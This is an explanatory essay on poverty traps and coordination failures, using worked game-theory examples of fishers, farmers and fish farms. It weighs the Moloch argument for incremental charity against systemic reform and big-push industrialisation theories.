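# Coordination traps in global poverty: the Moloch argument and the choice between incremental and systemic change

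## Equilibria, thresholds and poverty traps

Development economists have long asked why poverty can last for generations when nearly everyone would prefer less of it and nobody sets out to cause it. One answer is that each person's best choice depends on what other people do, so farmers, traders and officials can all act sensibly given how everyone else behaves and still produce a situation they all dislike. Economists call this a coordination failure or, where the poverty reinforces itself, a poverty trap. In a 2014 essay, the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander used the name Moloch for a related family of cases in which competitors must sacrifice something they all value or fall behind. People who accept that such situations exist still disagree about the remedy. Some would give help that has been shown to work, one household or village at a time, some favour a push large enough to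 move a whole economy, and others would start with the institutions that keep people poor.

In 2026 about 811 million people, one in ten, live on less than $3.00 a day, according to the World Bank's *Poverty, Prosperity, and Planet Report* (2026). The line is set in 2021 purchasing power parity dollars, which adjust for price differences between countries. World Bank staff defend it in *Why an extreme poverty line is still needed* (2026), partly because it reflects how the poorest countries define poverty. The 2026 figure is a projection from national accounts. The latest year with enough household surveys is 2024, for which the World Bank's September update gives 824 million. That is about 22 million fewer than its estimate six months earlier, so the last digits are unreliable.

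The trend in extreme poverty is clearer than its level. Around 2.3 billion people were extremely poor in 1990, and most of the fall since then came from growth in East and South Asia, according to the World Bank's *Poverty* overview. The rate has not changed since 2019, and the bank expects more extremely poor people in 2030 than today unless incomes per head grow faster. Samuel Kofi Tetteh Baah and Christoph Lakner report in the World Bank's *The extreme poor are being left behind in a growing world* (2026) that people below the line consumed an average of $1.80 a day in 1990 and consume $1.95 now, while the world average rose from $13 to $22. This comparison somewhat exaggerates the stagnation, because people who rise above the line are no longer included in the group's average.

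### Two games with different remedies

An equilibrium is a situation, good or bad, in which nobody would gain by changing only their own behaviour. Game theorists, who study choices that depend on other people's choices, distinguish two simple ways a bad equilibrium can arise.

Two hypothetical fishers, Asha and Binod, share a lake. Each can fish lightly, which preserves the stock, or heavily. The table gives their yearly earnings in invented units, with Asha's listed first.

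| | Binod fishes lightly | Binod fishes heavily |
|---|---|---|
| Asha fishes lightly | 60, 60 | 20, 80 |
| Asha fishes heavily | 80, 20 | 40, 40 |

If Binod fishes lightly, Asha earns 80 by fishing heavily and 60 by fishing lightly. If he fishes heavily, she earns 40 by fishing heavily and 20 by fishing lightly. She earns more by fishing heavily in both cases, and so does he, so they end up with 40 each, although they would earn 60 each if both fished lightly. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each party does better by defecting whatever the other does, and the bad outcome is the only equilibrium. Promising to fish lightly does not help, because either fisher gains 20 by breaking the promise. A fine of 25 for heavy fishing would make light fishing more profitable, since a heavy fisher would earn 55 or 15 and a light one 60 or 20. The village has to keep collecting the fine, because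 heavy fishing becomes more profitable again once it stops.

Neighbours who expect to share the lake for many years can sometimes limit their fishing without an outside enforcer. If everyone would respond to a single breach by fishing heavily from then on, holding back is in each neighbour's interest, with the numbers above, as long as they value next year's earnings at least half as much as this year's. The long relationship then has a good equilibrium as well as a bad one, which makes it resemble the other game.

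That game has a well-known real example. Samuel Bowles, in *Microeconomics* (2006), recalls talking to a sharecropper in the Indian village of Palanpur, where farmers sow their winter crops several weeks too late. The farmers knew that earlier sowing would give larger harvests. But nobody would go first, because birds would quickly eat the seed on any lone plot. Bowles asked whether a large group had ever agreed to sow on the same day. "If we knew how to do that," the farmer replied, "we would not be poor." With invented numbers again, two farmers in that position face these harvests:

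| | Binod sows early | Binod sows late |
|---|---|---|
| Asha sows early | 60, 60 | 10, 40 |
| Asha sows late | 40, 10 | 40, 40 |

Asha does best to sow when Binod does, whether early or late. Both sowing early and both sowing late are therefore equilibria, which makes this a coordination game (also called a stag hunt), in which an action is worth taking only if enough others take it. Late sowing is also safer, because it yields 40 whatever the neighbour does. Asha gains on average from sowing early only if she thinks Binod is more than 60 per cent likely to do the same.

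Here a common sowing date that everyone believes in would be enough. Once both farmers sow early, neither has any reason to go back, and nobody has to police them. A bad equilibrium like late sowing, which persists because no one gains by changing on their own, is a coordination trap. Misjudging which game people are playing can be expensive. If a donor gathers the fishers to sign a pledge, they will break it, and a government that fines late sowers every year pays for policing that the village needed for one season at most.

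### A village of 100 farmers

With more than two people, the question is how many have to switch. Suppose each of 100 farmers in a village can use an old method that earns 40 a season or a new one that earns 10 + 60*x*, where *x* is the share of the village using the new method. The return might rise with *x* because farmers learn from one another, or because a dealer stocks the right seed only when enough people buy it. Economists call it a complementarity when one party's investment raises the return on another's.

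The new method pays about 10 when nobody uses it, so no single farmer wants to try it, and 70 when everybody uses it, so nobody wants to switch back. The two methods pay the same when 10 + 60*x* = 40, which puts the threshold at *x* = one half. If more than half the farmers use the new method, the village moves towards the better equilibrium by itself, and if fewer do, it slides back to the old method.

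| Share using the new method | New method pays | With a subsidy of 10 | With a subsidy of 31 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10 | 20 | 41 |
| 30% | 28 | 38 | 59 |
| 34% | 30.4 | 40.4 | 61.4 |
| 51% | 40.6 | 50.6 | 71.6 |
| 100% | 70 | 80 | 101 |

Suppose a charity persuades 30 farmers to switch for one season. Each earns 28, and the charity covers the 12 they each lose by switching, at a total cost of 360. When the season ends, those 30 go back to the old method, and the other 70 never had a reason to change, so the money has no lasting effect. If the charity had recruited 51 farmers, each would have earned 40.6 without any top-up. The other 49 would have seen that the new method paid better, and once they had all switched, the village would have earned 3,000 more each season with no further help.

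A continuing subsidy of 10 for every user raises the new method's payoff to 20 + 60*x* and lowers the threshold to one third. Recruiting 30 farmers still fails, but 34 are now enough. With a subsidy above 30, even the first farmer to switch gains, so the low equilibrium disappears.

The village can therefore leave its low equilibrium by crossing the threshold, as the 51 farmers do. It can also leave if somebody changes the fundamentals, which are the conditions, such as technology, infrastructure, prices and law, that determine which equilibria exist. The subsidy does this, and a road or a hardier seed would too. Finally, the village can leave if people change their expectations, as when a credible announcement convinces every farmer that the others will switch this season. A guarantee that nobody who switches will earn less than 40 might achieve this at no cost, because no payments are due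 if more than half the village believes it and switches.

It is less clear how far expectations alone can move an economy. In *History vs. Expectations*, Krugman (1989) models an economy with complementarities and adjustment costs. Either the economy's starting point or people's beliefs about the future can select the equilibrium, depending on the size of those costs and the other parameters. When people adjust slowly, the starting point tends to decide the outcome. In *History and Coordination Failure*, Adserà and Ray (1998) find that, under some plausible conditions, optimism can free a community from its starting point only if complementarities coexist with external costs elsewhere in the economy.

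Suppose the benefit in the village arrives a season late, so that the new method pays according to *last* season's share of users. A farmer who fully expects everyone else to switch still does best to switch a season later, after the others have borne the bad first season. Since every farmer reasons this way, nobody switches. The guarantee now costs money, about 30 for each of 51 farmers. Bandiera, Burgess and colleagues make a similar point in *Poverty Traps* (2026), a review of the past quarter century of research. They call the notion of coordination misleading because it may suggest that a poor society can jump to a richer equilibrium simply by believing in it.

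Incremental help can work by more than one of these routes. A charity that adds ten farmers a year, and keeps supporting those it already has, passes the halfway mark in its sixth year. Small improvements in fundamentals also add up. If better seed and a better road lift the lone farmer's return from 10 to 25, the threshold falls from one half to one quarter, even though farmers' behaviour does not yet change. Further improvements of the same size would remove the low equilibrium. Adoption would then spread quickly, and the early improvements would have contributed as much to it as the last one.

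The example depends on all farmers being alike, which is rarely true of real villages. In *From Critical Transitions to Sustainability Transformations*, Krueger, Halder and colleagues (2026) reviewed the use of terms such as "tipping point" across physics, ecology and the social sciences and found it often loose. In one of their illustrations, a bundle of identical fibres under a growing load can snap all at once, but if the fibres differ widely in strength, damage may build up gradually with no single catastrophic threshold. They point out that a standard model of social thresholds, by the sociologist Mark Granovetter, has the same structure.

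Suppose farmers earn anything from 0 to 80 with the old method, spread evenly across the village, so that the average is still 40. The dozen who earn less than 10 switch whatever the others do. That raises the new method's return to about 17, which draws in the farmers who earn less than that, and so on. Adoption stops when half the village has switched, because the new method then pays 40 and everyone still using the old one earns more. This is the village's only equilibrium, so if a charity pushed everyone into the new method for a season, adoption would drift back to one half. Whether a brief push can succeed therefore depends on how much people differ as well as on how much they gain from one another's choices.

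### Traps inside one household

A single household can also face a threshold in its finances. Economists describe this with a transition curve, which plots a household's wealth this year on the horizontal axis and its wealth next year on the vertical axis. Wealth stays the same along the 45-degree diagonal. The household gets richer where the curve lies above the diagonal and poorer where it lies below. According to a post on the World Bank's Development Impact blog, the change in a household's assets equals its production minus consumption and depreciation.

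In a poverty trap the curve is S-shaped and crosses the diagonal three times. At the lowest crossing it passes from above the diagonal to below it, so a household slightly richer than this point loses wealth, one slightly poorer gains, and both return to it. The highest crossing is stable for the same reason, at a level of comparative comfort. The middle crossing is the threshold. There the curve passes from below the diagonal to above it, so a household that starts out poorer than this point sinks and one that starts out richer rises.

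Suppose a family without a cow keeps four fifths of its wealth each year and adds 20 from casual labour. Its wealth settles at 100, where the fifth it loses equals the 20 it earns. A family with at least 250 can keep a cow and adds 100 a year, so its wealth settles at 500. If a family at the lower level receives 100, its wealth rises to 200, then falls to 180 and 164 on its way back to 100. If it receives 160 instead, its wealth rises to 260, then 308 and 346 on its way to 500. On a graph of next year's wealth against this year's, the curve jumps at 250 across the diagonal, the line where wealth stays the same, because a cow is an indivisible purchase. The curve would bend smoothly if the family were accumulating health or nutrition. Economists disagree about whether data from Bangladesh show a real threshold of this kind, and according to *The Sisyphean Pursuit of Evidence for Poverty Traps*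 (2026), far more papers assume such thresholds than demonstrate them.

If the family cannot keep a cow, perhaps because the district has no pasture, the curve crosses the diagonal only once, at 100. The family is as poor as before, but after a gift of 160 it has 260, then 228, then 202, and eventually the whole gift is gone. The family is poor but not in a trap, although some economists use the word for a single low equilibrium too. Bandiera and colleagues reserve it for cases with at least two equilibria, because the remedies differ. A trapped family needs one large transfer, while a family at a single low equilibrium needs regular support or better fundamentals. An extra 20 every year would hold this family at 200 for as long as the payments continued.

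A vicious circle does not always create a trap. *Do Poverty Traps Exist?* (Kraay and McKenzie 2014) shows this with a model of a country that saves little while it is poor and more once its capital passes a certain level. If that level is above the point where a low-saving country's capital stops growing, the country is trapped. If it is slightly below, the country slowly builds up enough capital to pass it without help, then prospers. In the family's case, a programme that reduced the wealth needed to keep a cow to less than 100 would likewise let the family escape without being given a cow.

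Long stagnation does not show that a country is in a poverty trap, since persistently poor institutions or low productivity would produce the same record. Kraay and McKenzie note that income per head in Burundi was $347 in 1960 and $396 in 2010, and that Haiti and Nicaragua were slightly poorer in 2010 than in 1960. Such cases are also uncommon. The poorest fifth of the 110 countries in their data grew by 2.2 per cent a year over the period, marginally faster than the richest fifth. This is strong evidence that poor countries in general are not trapped, but weaker evidence about any one country, because growth rates varied about three times as widely within the poorest fifth as within the richest.

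### Traps between people

A household trap is a poverty trap within one family's finances, as when a family would prosper with a cow but has too little wealth to keep one. A societal trap works through the interaction of many people or firms, and it can keep a village of identical farmers poor even though none of them faces a threshold alone. Not every situation with more than one equilibrium involves poverty. Bandiera and colleagues give the example of traffic, where driving on the left and driving on the right are both equilibria and neither makes anyone poor. They also distinguish cases in which poverty is incidental to the difficulty of moving between equilibria, as when each farmer waits for a neighbour to test a new seed, from cases in which poverty itself is the obstacle, as when a factory fails because too few people nearby can afford its goods. The economist Paul Rosenstein-Rodan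 made the argument about factories in 1943, and others later turned it into a formal model.

Poverty can persist across a society even when individual families move in and out of it. In *Inequality Traps*, Ghatak and Newman (2026) model an economy in which families rise and fall from one generation to the next. Where many people are poor, they compete for work and wages stay low. Low wages slow down saving, so many people stay poor. The same economy, with the same technology and preferences, could sustain high wages if it started with wealth more evenly spread. In the low-wage state, a charity that lifts one family out of poverty doesn't change the wage, and families who have bad luck keep moving down as others move up. Ghatak and Newman conclude that microfinance or asset transfers would help if individual households were trapped, but not in this economy, where redistribution or a minimum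 wage might. They show that such an economy is possible, but not that any given country is one.

The two kinds of trap may reinforce each other. Families at subsistence level buy little, which leaves firms with few customers and little reason to hire. Bandiera and colleagues think this link is plausible and important, but they say evidence on it is missing.

An incremental intervention leaves the surrounding rules as they are, and its benefit grows roughly in proportion to its scale; twice as many school meals feed about twice as many children. Systemic change alters the rules, norms or institutions under which everyone acts, for example through an enforceable fishing law or a minimum wage. Some programmes fit neither description well. The charity in the village of 100 farmers hands out ordinary seed and changes no laws, yet recruiting the fifty-first farmer achieves more than recruiting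 the first fifty combined. A minimum wage changes the rules, but in an economy with only one equilibrium its effects would last only as long as the government enforced it.

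## The Moloch argument and the case for incremental help

Moloch was an ancient god of child sacrifice, and the poet Allen Ginsberg used the name for the cruelty and ugliness of modern civilisation. Alexander, in *Meditations on Moloch* (2014), takes up a question he finds in Ginsberg's poem: "if everyone hates the current system, who perpetuates it?" Many commentators on Ginsberg answer that capitalists do. Alexander thinks capitalism is a large part of the story, but he sees the same pattern among governments, cancer cells and rats. Competitors respond sensibly to incentives that nobody designed, and together they produce a world that none of them wanted. He speaks of a god because this makes it easier to notice that no person is in charge.

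### Multipolar traps and poverty

Alexander calls these situations multipolar traps. Several parties compete for something, such as customers or land, and one gains an advantage by giving up something they all value. The others must make the same sacrifice or disappear. Once they have all made it, nobody has an advantage and the thing they valued is gone. The process then repeats with whatever else they could give up. He thinks competition in ten of his fourteen examples is fierce enough to push everyone towards subsistence. In the other four, which include science and the US Congress, something outside the competition softens it, and the result is waste.

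One of the ten is the Malthusian trap. Thomas Malthus argued in 1798 that food supplies grow by steady additions while population multiplies. This summary comes from a historian's blog post, *Fireside Friday, September 19, 2025 (On the Use and Abuse of Malthus)* (2025), and the historian warns that it is greatly simplified. In Alexander's version, a few rats reach an island full of food and at first have time for art. After some generations of large families, there are ten thousand rats, as many as the island can feed, and some of every new generation die. Rats that give up art to look for food lose slightly fewer of their young, so eventually no rat makes art. A group that limits itself to two offspring per couple doesn't last either, because its more numerous rivals overwhelm it.

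Employers can face the same pressure. Alexander imagines a garment maker who sells at almost no profit and would like to pay his workers more. Higher wages would raise his prices, and he would lose customers to cheaper rivals. Many of those rivals may also want to pay more, but none can do so without a guarantee that the others will not undercut them.

His third case is a lake with a thousand fish farms, each of which would earn $1,000 a month if the water were clean. Each farm's waste lowers every farm's earnings by $1 a month, and a filter that removes the waste costs its owner $300 a month. If *n* farms run without filters, each of them earns 1,000 − *n* dollars a month and each farm with a filter earns 700 − *n*.

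| Farms without filters | A farm without a filter earns | A farm with a filter earns |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | $700 |
| 1 | $999 | $699 |
| 400 | $600 | $300 |
| 1,000 | $0 | – |

A farm that turns off its filter saves $300 and loses $1 to its own pollution, so it gains $299 no matter how many others have done the same. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and it ends with no farm earning anything. In Alexander's story, every farmer except Mike signs a voluntary pact to use filters. Mike earns $999 while the rest earn $699, and they gradually copy him.

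Alexander gives four reasons why most societies live above subsistence. The first is a temporary excess of resources. When a dead whale sinks to the sea floor, the first animals to find it feast until others arrive, and he thinks humanity is living through such a period now. The second is physical limits, since a slave owner who starved his slaves would get less work out of them. The third is that competition sometimes rewards what people value. An Ethiopian coffee plantation has to please its American customers and pay enough to attract Ethiopian workers, although a baby boom that left five workers for every job would let it cut wages and worsen conditions until it reached the physical limits. The fourth is coordination, meaning an agreement and a way of enforcing it. Governments provide this through law, and guilds, religions and groups of friends provide it on a smaller scale. He regards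 only coordination as a good reason for hope, though he adds that governments fall into traps of their own. He ends by arguing that only a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people, could defeat Moloch for good, if it shared human values.

### From Marx to Moloch

Effective altruism is a movement that uses evidence and cost-effectiveness estimates to decide how to do the most good. In *Of Marx and Moloch* (2025), the blogger Lennox describes trying to convert its members to socialism. Lennox discovered the movement in 2018 through a book by the philosopher Peter Singer and accepted that people ought to give a significant part of their resources to effective global charities. But Lennox also believed that capitalism was the root cause of poverty, which would mean that charity only relieved the symptoms. Lennox reasoned that if this was true, a rigorous analysis should show it,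 and went back to university to study sociology and economics.

GiveWell, an organisation that evaluates charities, builds detailed probabilistic models of what each one achieves. The first difficulty was that Lennox saw no way to model the transformation of an economy in the same way. Analytical Marxism looked more promising. Its proponents were academics who, from the late 1970s, used analytical philosophy and rational choice theory to rebuild Marx's theory, starting from the decisions of individuals.

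Lennox found their conclusions disappointing. The philosopher Jerry Cohen thought the principles of socialism attractive, since people on a camping trip naturally share things, but he doubted that anyone yet knew how to run a whole society on them. The sociologist Erik Olin Wright rejected revolution in favour of a universal basic income and more participatory democracy, which might eventually lead to socialism. Jon Elster, another founding member, left in the 1980s, having come to think that nothing remained of Marxism once the group had removed the nonsense.

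Lennox then began to doubt that a general theory of society can show anyone how to improve it. Natural selection is in some sense the root cause of cancer, but understanding it more deeply would not help cancer researchers much. They need to know about cells and genes. A course in public economics and Alexander's essay finished changing Lennox's mind. Lennox had believed that capitalists turn their wealth into political power and use it to preserve a system that benefits them. That view now seemed to overestimate how well the rich and powerful coordinate. Misaligned incentives, from individuals up to nation states, seemed to explain most social problems better than class rule.

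The argument for incremental help that comes out of this has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Nobody controls the system, not even the capitalist class.
2. Nobody can change it alone.
3. Knowing the root cause of a problem does not supply a remedy.
4. Someone who wants to reduce poverty should therefore give where help demonstrably works.

Lennox does not draw the practical conclusion, conceding only that effective altruists may have had a point about how hard systemic change is. That conclusion is the title of the follow-up post, *Pragmatic Socialists Should Support Effective Altruism*.

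Lennox also argues that class politics in particular is close to unworkable. People's beliefs follow their own needs and temperaments, which vary widely within a class, so workers rarely want the same things. Even those who do are tempted to leave the risks to others. A reader replied that religions and nations are just as varied and still coordinate, and that workers did win minimum wages and a forty-hour week. This is a good reply. Lennox's argument shows why such campaigns are difficult, but it cannot show that they are impossible, because some have succeeded.

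### Causes that have opponents

Alexander, in *Beware Systemic Change* (2015), had already given a different reason for caution, in answer to the philosopher Amia Srinivasan's criticism that effective altruism leaves institutions as they are. He calls healing the sick "man versus nature", because almost everyone wants it done and only resources are lacking. He calls raising the minimum wage "man versus man", because many people think it would do harm and work to prevent it. Some political causes are closer to healing the sick. For example, he thinks people of all parties dislike corporate welfare, and that it survives because too few of them pay attention.

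Money spent on contested causes can cancel out. If some altruists raise $10 million for the Democrats and others raise $10 million for the Republicans, neither party gains an advantage from $20 million that could have fed the hungry. In Alexander's dialogue on this argument, Alice objects that effective altruists think alike and would mostly give to the same side. Bob answers that they would then have to pick the right side, and if they are wrong half the time, their contributions still cancel out. He doubts that they can judge politics better than everyone else who has tried, noting that most investors who research their stocks carefully don't beat the market.

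Bob's doubt can greatly reduce a campaign's expected benefit. Suppose a campaign does as much harm when its backers are wrong as good when they are right. If they are right 60 per cent of the time, the expected benefit is one fifth of the full benefit (0.6 minus 0.4). To match a charity whose effects are certain, the campaign would have to do five times as much good per dollar when its backers are right. That is a demanding standard, but advocates of large reforms often claim to exceed it.

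Bob's larger worry is that the harm may far exceed the possible good. Friedrich Engels took a job he disliked in his father's Manchester company to support Karl Marx while Marx wrote *Das Kapital*. Engels had picked the most influential thinker of his era, and the work he funded led to revolutions in a dozen countries. Bob thinks the result was mass murder without any lasting benefit, and that one Engels undoes the work of hundreds of people who make modest improvements. The example shows that a disaster is possible, but it is weak evidence of how likely one is, because Bob chose it for its outcome. An estimate of the average outcome would also have to include the campaigners who ended the slave trade, who fought powerful opponents too. Alice suggests leaving whole economic systems alone and keeping to changes with fairly predictable effects, which would still allow a good deal of reform.

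After reading the comments, Alexander added a note saying he was no longer sure he agreed with this part of the essay, which includes the points about cancelling donations and Engels. He still stands by his other argument, that politics would divide effective altruists and put off recruits, though he allows that other considerations might outweigh it. His evidence is that several people threatened to leave the movement after a conference that had advertised vegetarian meals added meat. The risk of division may be a good reason for one movement to avoid politics, but it has no bearing on whether new laws or institutions would reduce poverty.

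### Does the conclusion follow?

The first two premises are compatible with the opposite conclusion. Nobody controls the village of 100 farmers and no farmer can change it alone, but 51 of them acting together can, and the change needs no enforcement afterwards.

Solving a prisoner's dilemma also takes enforcement, though not necessarily of everyone. If *k* of the thousand fish farms bind themselves to use filters and the rest pollute, each member of the group earns *k* − 300 dollars a month. Farms earn nothing when everyone pollutes, so members of any group larger than 300 are better off than they would be then. With 500 members, each earns $200 while each outsider earns $500. The members may resent this, and any one of them could gain $299 by leaving, so the group needs a penalty larger than that.

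Alexander's opening example also has a way out. He imagines a country where everyone must give themselves electric shocks for eight hours a day and help to kill anyone who refuses or who fails to enforce the rule. This is a coordination trap without competition, and if everyone stopped on the same day, nobody would have a reason to start again. *Slaying Alexander's Moloch* (2015), by Artir of the blog Nintil, describes how that might happen. A family agrees over dinner that the rule is absurd, none of them believes the others would kill a relative, and the agreement spreads from friend to friend. This could work only where people seldom inform on each other, but many real communities meet that condition.

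The premises do support incremental help from a donor who has to act alone. A bed net protects a child whether or not anyone else buys one, whereas the thirtieth farmer to try the new method achieves nothing lasting unless 21 more follow. A donor who doesn't know what others will do has good reason to buy the net. But donors can pool their money, and a charity with enough of it can recruit 51 farmers or pay to police a pact. The argument therefore also needs the premise that large enough groups rarely form or cost too much to assemble. Lennox says that coordination is extremely difficult, which is often true, but it is much harder across a world economy than in a village.

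The third premise, about root causes, also counts against misaligned incentives, the explanation Lennox adopted in place of capitalism. It is about as general, and a reformer who knows only that a village has a coordination problem does not know whether it needs a common sowing date or a permanent fine. Wright's conclusions aren't an argument for bed nets either. He gave up on revolution, but a universal basic income would still change the rules under which everyone lives.

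The researcher Richard Ngo goes further in *Meditations on Mot*. He blames another Canaanite god, Mot, for everything people suffer because a technology does not exist, from uncured diseases to poverty. Blaming Mot explains nothing, since every technology is missing until somebody invents it. Ngo thinks coordination is also missing by default, so blaming Moloch for a bad outcome adds no information. One speaker in his dialogue says improving technology is far more practical than improving government or social trust, which are hard to improve and can easily get worse. For a poor village, this would favour a hardier seed over a pact between farmers, although somebody still has to pay for the seed's development and persuade farmers to try it.

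If bad incentives operate at every level of society, they also affect charities. Another reader of Lennox's essay pointed out that effective altruist organisations depend heavily on wealthy donors, who have little reason to pay for attacks on the system that made them rich. This makes the movement's lack of enthusiasm for socialism weaker evidence against socialism, though it doesn't show that the movement chose its causes badly.

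### How much cooperation survives

Artir thinks that Alexander makes the world look worse than it is by assuming that people are completely selfish, and that assuming they are only 95 per cent selfish would help a great deal. Taken literally, that figure would not save the fish farms. A filter costs its owner $299 a month more than he gains from cleaner water, and it saves the other 999 farms $1 each. A farmer who values a neighbour's dollar at five cents counts those savings as about $50 and leaves the filter off. He would have to value a neighbour's dollar at 30 cents to keep the filter running.

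Artir's main point is that a little concern for others can achieve more if it leads people to build institutions. He would have the fish farmers sign a court-enforced contract that takes effect only if all 1,000 sign, so each farmer chooses between earning $700 and earning nothing. Once the contract is in force, fines make cheating unprofitable. Artir sees that a farmer could demand payment for his signature. If each of the others paid him $100 a month, he would earn $100,600 and they would earn $600, which is still better than nothing. A contract that needed only 900 signatures would take away his bargaining power, but up to 100 farms could then pollute without paying.

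Both contracts need a working court. Artir observes, in a passage about factory safety, that courts work better in richer countries, so this remedy is probably hardest to use where poverty is worst.

Artir also disputes the garment example. Sweatshop wages are low, he writes, but higher than what the workers could earn elsewhere, and they are rising. Owners who conceal that a building is dangerous may not care about the people inside it. If so, a guarantee that rivals won't undercut them would change nothing, and workers would need a safety law. Artir, who is broadly libertarian, accepts that there is a case for one.

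In *Moloch Hasn't Won* (2019), Zvi Mowshowitz thinks that the pessimists instinctively feel people must make any sacrifice that makes them more competitive, because otherwise a rival will. That would be true under perfect competition, where the slightest disadvantage is fatal, but most competition is looser. Kingdoms, for example, don't reliably expand until they break. His point is probably weakest for some of the poorest producers, such as farmers who all sell the same grain or workshops that compete only on price, because they are closer to perfect competition than most businesses are.

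According to the LessWrong post *Why Moloch is actually the God of Evolutionary Prisoner's Dilemmas*, both admirers and critics of the Moloch argument have used the wrong model. In an ordinary prisoner's dilemma, a player who cooperates with a defector earns less but survives, whereas Alexander's artistic rats and generous employers disappear. The post therefore models a large population whose members meet in random pairs, play a prisoner's dilemma, and leave offspring in proportion to what they earn. The share of cooperators, *x*, changes at the rate *x*(1 − *x*)(*C* − *D*), where *C* and *D* are the average earnings of cooperators and defectors.

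Suppose the members are fishers who share lakes in pairs, with the same earnings as Asha and Binod in the fishing example. Light fishers then earn 20 + 40*x* on average and heavy fishers 40 + 40*x*, so heavy fishers always earn 20 more and their share keeps growing. If light fishers start as 99 per cent of the population, they fall below half in 15 generations and below 1 per cent in 24. Average earnings fall from almost 60 to about 40 over the same period.

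Artir and Ngo both point to how much people cooperate. The post's author uses this model to reply that the cooperation may depend on temporary abundance, perhaps from the discovery of fossil fuels, and could decline once the abundance ends. Nobody can test this yet. It would still be a reason to act on poverty soon, because pacts and reforms should be easier to arrange now than later. The same reader who defended class politics made this point to Lennox.

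This kind of selection also seems to fit firms better than families. A firm that pays more than its rivals may go bankrupt, but a farmer who shares water with his neighbours does not usually disappear from the village. In the discussion below the post, its author accepts that cooperation can survive even in evolutionary models if players remember past encounters or deal mainly with their neighbours. Both conditions hold in most villages.

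### When population absorbs the gains

The Malthusian trap is a problem for incremental help because population growth can cancel the gains. Suppose an island's farms feed 1,000 people at bare subsistence, and a charity raises the harvest by 10 per cent. Everyone eats a tenth more at first, but then more children survive, the population grows to 1,100, and everyone is at subsistence again. If the population grew by 2 per cent a year, the gain would be gone in about five years.

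Saving lives directly would be worse for incomes. Suppose that each year, for every 1,000 people, 40 babies are born whatever the level of income and 60 − 20*y* people die, where *y* is income per head relative to today's. Births and deaths then balance at today's income. Bed nets that prevent five deaths per 1,000 at every level of income lower the death rate to 55 − 20*y*. The population grows, and income falls as there is less land for each person, until births and deaths balance again at *y* = 0.75. Deaths are back at 40 per 1,000, and people are a quarter poorer. The nets have still done some good, because the people they saved lived longer and more people are alive.

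A larger gift would disappear in the same way, so the objection also applies to a big push. To escape, a society needs technology that keeps improving faster than its population grows, or parents who choose to have fewer children. Artir notes that today's rich countries escaped through rapid innovation after the Industrial Revolution, though nobody had set out to solve the problem, and that women there now have fewer than two children on average. The simple model also fails to predict the fall in extreme poverty since 1990, which happened while the world's population kept growing. But that fall came mostly from growth in Asia, and it doesn't show how birth rates in the poorest countries respond to aid.

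The response does not have to be large. In the example with the nets, suppose that parents who see more of their children survive have slightly smaller families, and births fall from 40 to 35 per 1,000. Births and deaths then balance at today's income, and people live about 29 years on average instead of 25. If births fell further, the nets would make the island richer.

Competition can also absorb gains without any change in births, when people use extra money to bid for something in fixed supply. In another of Alexander's examples, parents take second jobs to afford a house near a good school. Other parents do the same, prices rise, and families end up in the same houses with less time at home. A charity that raised everyone's income in a district might raise the rent of its best land. Bed nets, vaccinations and school meals are much less prone to this, because a child who receives one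 is no worse off when the neighbours' children receive one too.

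## The case for a big push

Advocates of a big push think that poor countries stay poor because of a coordination problem that bed nets and school meals cannot solve. Many firms there could earn more with modern methods if they all modernised together, but a firm that modernises alone loses money, so none goes first. A big push is a large, temporary and coordinated investment meant to get enough firms to modernise together for the change to be profitable.

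### The shoe factory

The argument comes from wartime planning for Eastern Europe. Rosenstein-Rodan (1943), in *Problems of Industrialisation of Eastern and South-Eastern Europe*, assumed that 20 to 25 million people there, about a quarter of the population, had too little useful farm work. He imagined moving 20,000 of them into a large shoe factory. The factory would have to pay them much more than they had lived on before, to cover extra food, its transport to town, and housing. If they spent all their wages on shoes, they would buy about nine tenths of the factory's output. But they would spend most of their wages on other things, so the factory would have to find other customers. If a million workers instead went into a range of industries making the things workers buy, they would be one another's customers.

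Rosenstein-Rodan concluded that one organisation, which he provisionally named the Eastern European Industrial Trust, should plan and finance all the new industries as if they were a single firm. One reason was that a firm that trains workers may lose what it spent on them when they leave for another employer, while a trust that owned all the employers would not. He thought that training and housing a million workers a year would cost more than £100 million, in a region whose total income he put at £2,000 million.

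His other example was an underground railway whose fares would not cover its costs. A company bought the land and houses along the route before building the line, and the rise in their value more than covered the loss. In the same way, the trust would collect the gains that each industry passes on to others. The American economist Allyn Young, who devised the railway example, suggested that such gains should not count, because property lost value in the districts that people left. Rosenstein-Rodan replied that farmland would not lose value when surplus workers moved away.

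He wanted foreign loans to supply up to half the capital, because a region that industrialised alone would have to cut consumption that was already very low. Some of the new industries would have to export to repay the loans. Alacevich (2019) writes that economists often treat the article as the birth certificate of development economics, and that its theory became the field's orthodoxy after the war.

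The economist Ragnar Nurkse wrote that "a country is poor because it is poor." He argued in *Growth in Underdeveloped Countries* (1952) that small markets keep poor countries poor. Firms do not invest in machinery because too few people can afford their products. People cannot afford them because their productivity is low, and it is low largely because firms have not invested in machinery. Nurkse therefore wanted investment in many industries at once.

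Albert Hirschman disagreed in 1958. According to Glăvan's *Coordination Economics, Poverty Traps, and the Market Process* (2008), he thought poor countries were also short of managers and entrepreneurs, so they should concentrate on the few sectors whose growth would do most to make other investments worthwhile.

### When one factory helps another

Murphy, Shleifer and Vishny (1989), in *Industrialization and the Big Push*, turned the shoe factory into a formal model and found that the original argument was incomplete. Their economy has many sectors that each make one product, and consumers spend the same amount on every product. Suppose each sector has 100 workers. With cottage methods, each worker makes one unit, sells it for 1 and earns 1, so spending on each product is 100.

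One firm in each sector could build a factory in which a worker makes two units. Setting up the factory takes a fixed number of extra workers, who produce nothing. The firm cannot charge more than 1 per unit, because customers would buy from the cottage producers instead. It has no reason to charge less, because consumers spend the same amount on its product at any price.

Suppose factory workers also earn 1, and setting up a factory takes 55 workers. A lone factory needs 50 more to make the 100 units it can sell, so it pays 105 in wages and loses 5. Its owner then has less to spend, which slightly shrinks the market for the next factory. If every sector built one, each would have only 45 workers left for production, sell 90 units and lose 10. If setting up took 45 workers instead, a lone factory would earn 5 and its owner's spending would increase demand for the others, so factories would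 spread without a push.

With a setup cost of exactly 50, a factory breaks even whether or not others build. At any other cost the economy therefore has only one equilibrium, with factories everywhere if the cost is lower and nowhere if it is higher. If a factory adds to other firms' sales only through its profits, a factory that loses money reduces those sales, so firms that would each lose money by modernising alone would also lose money by modernising together.

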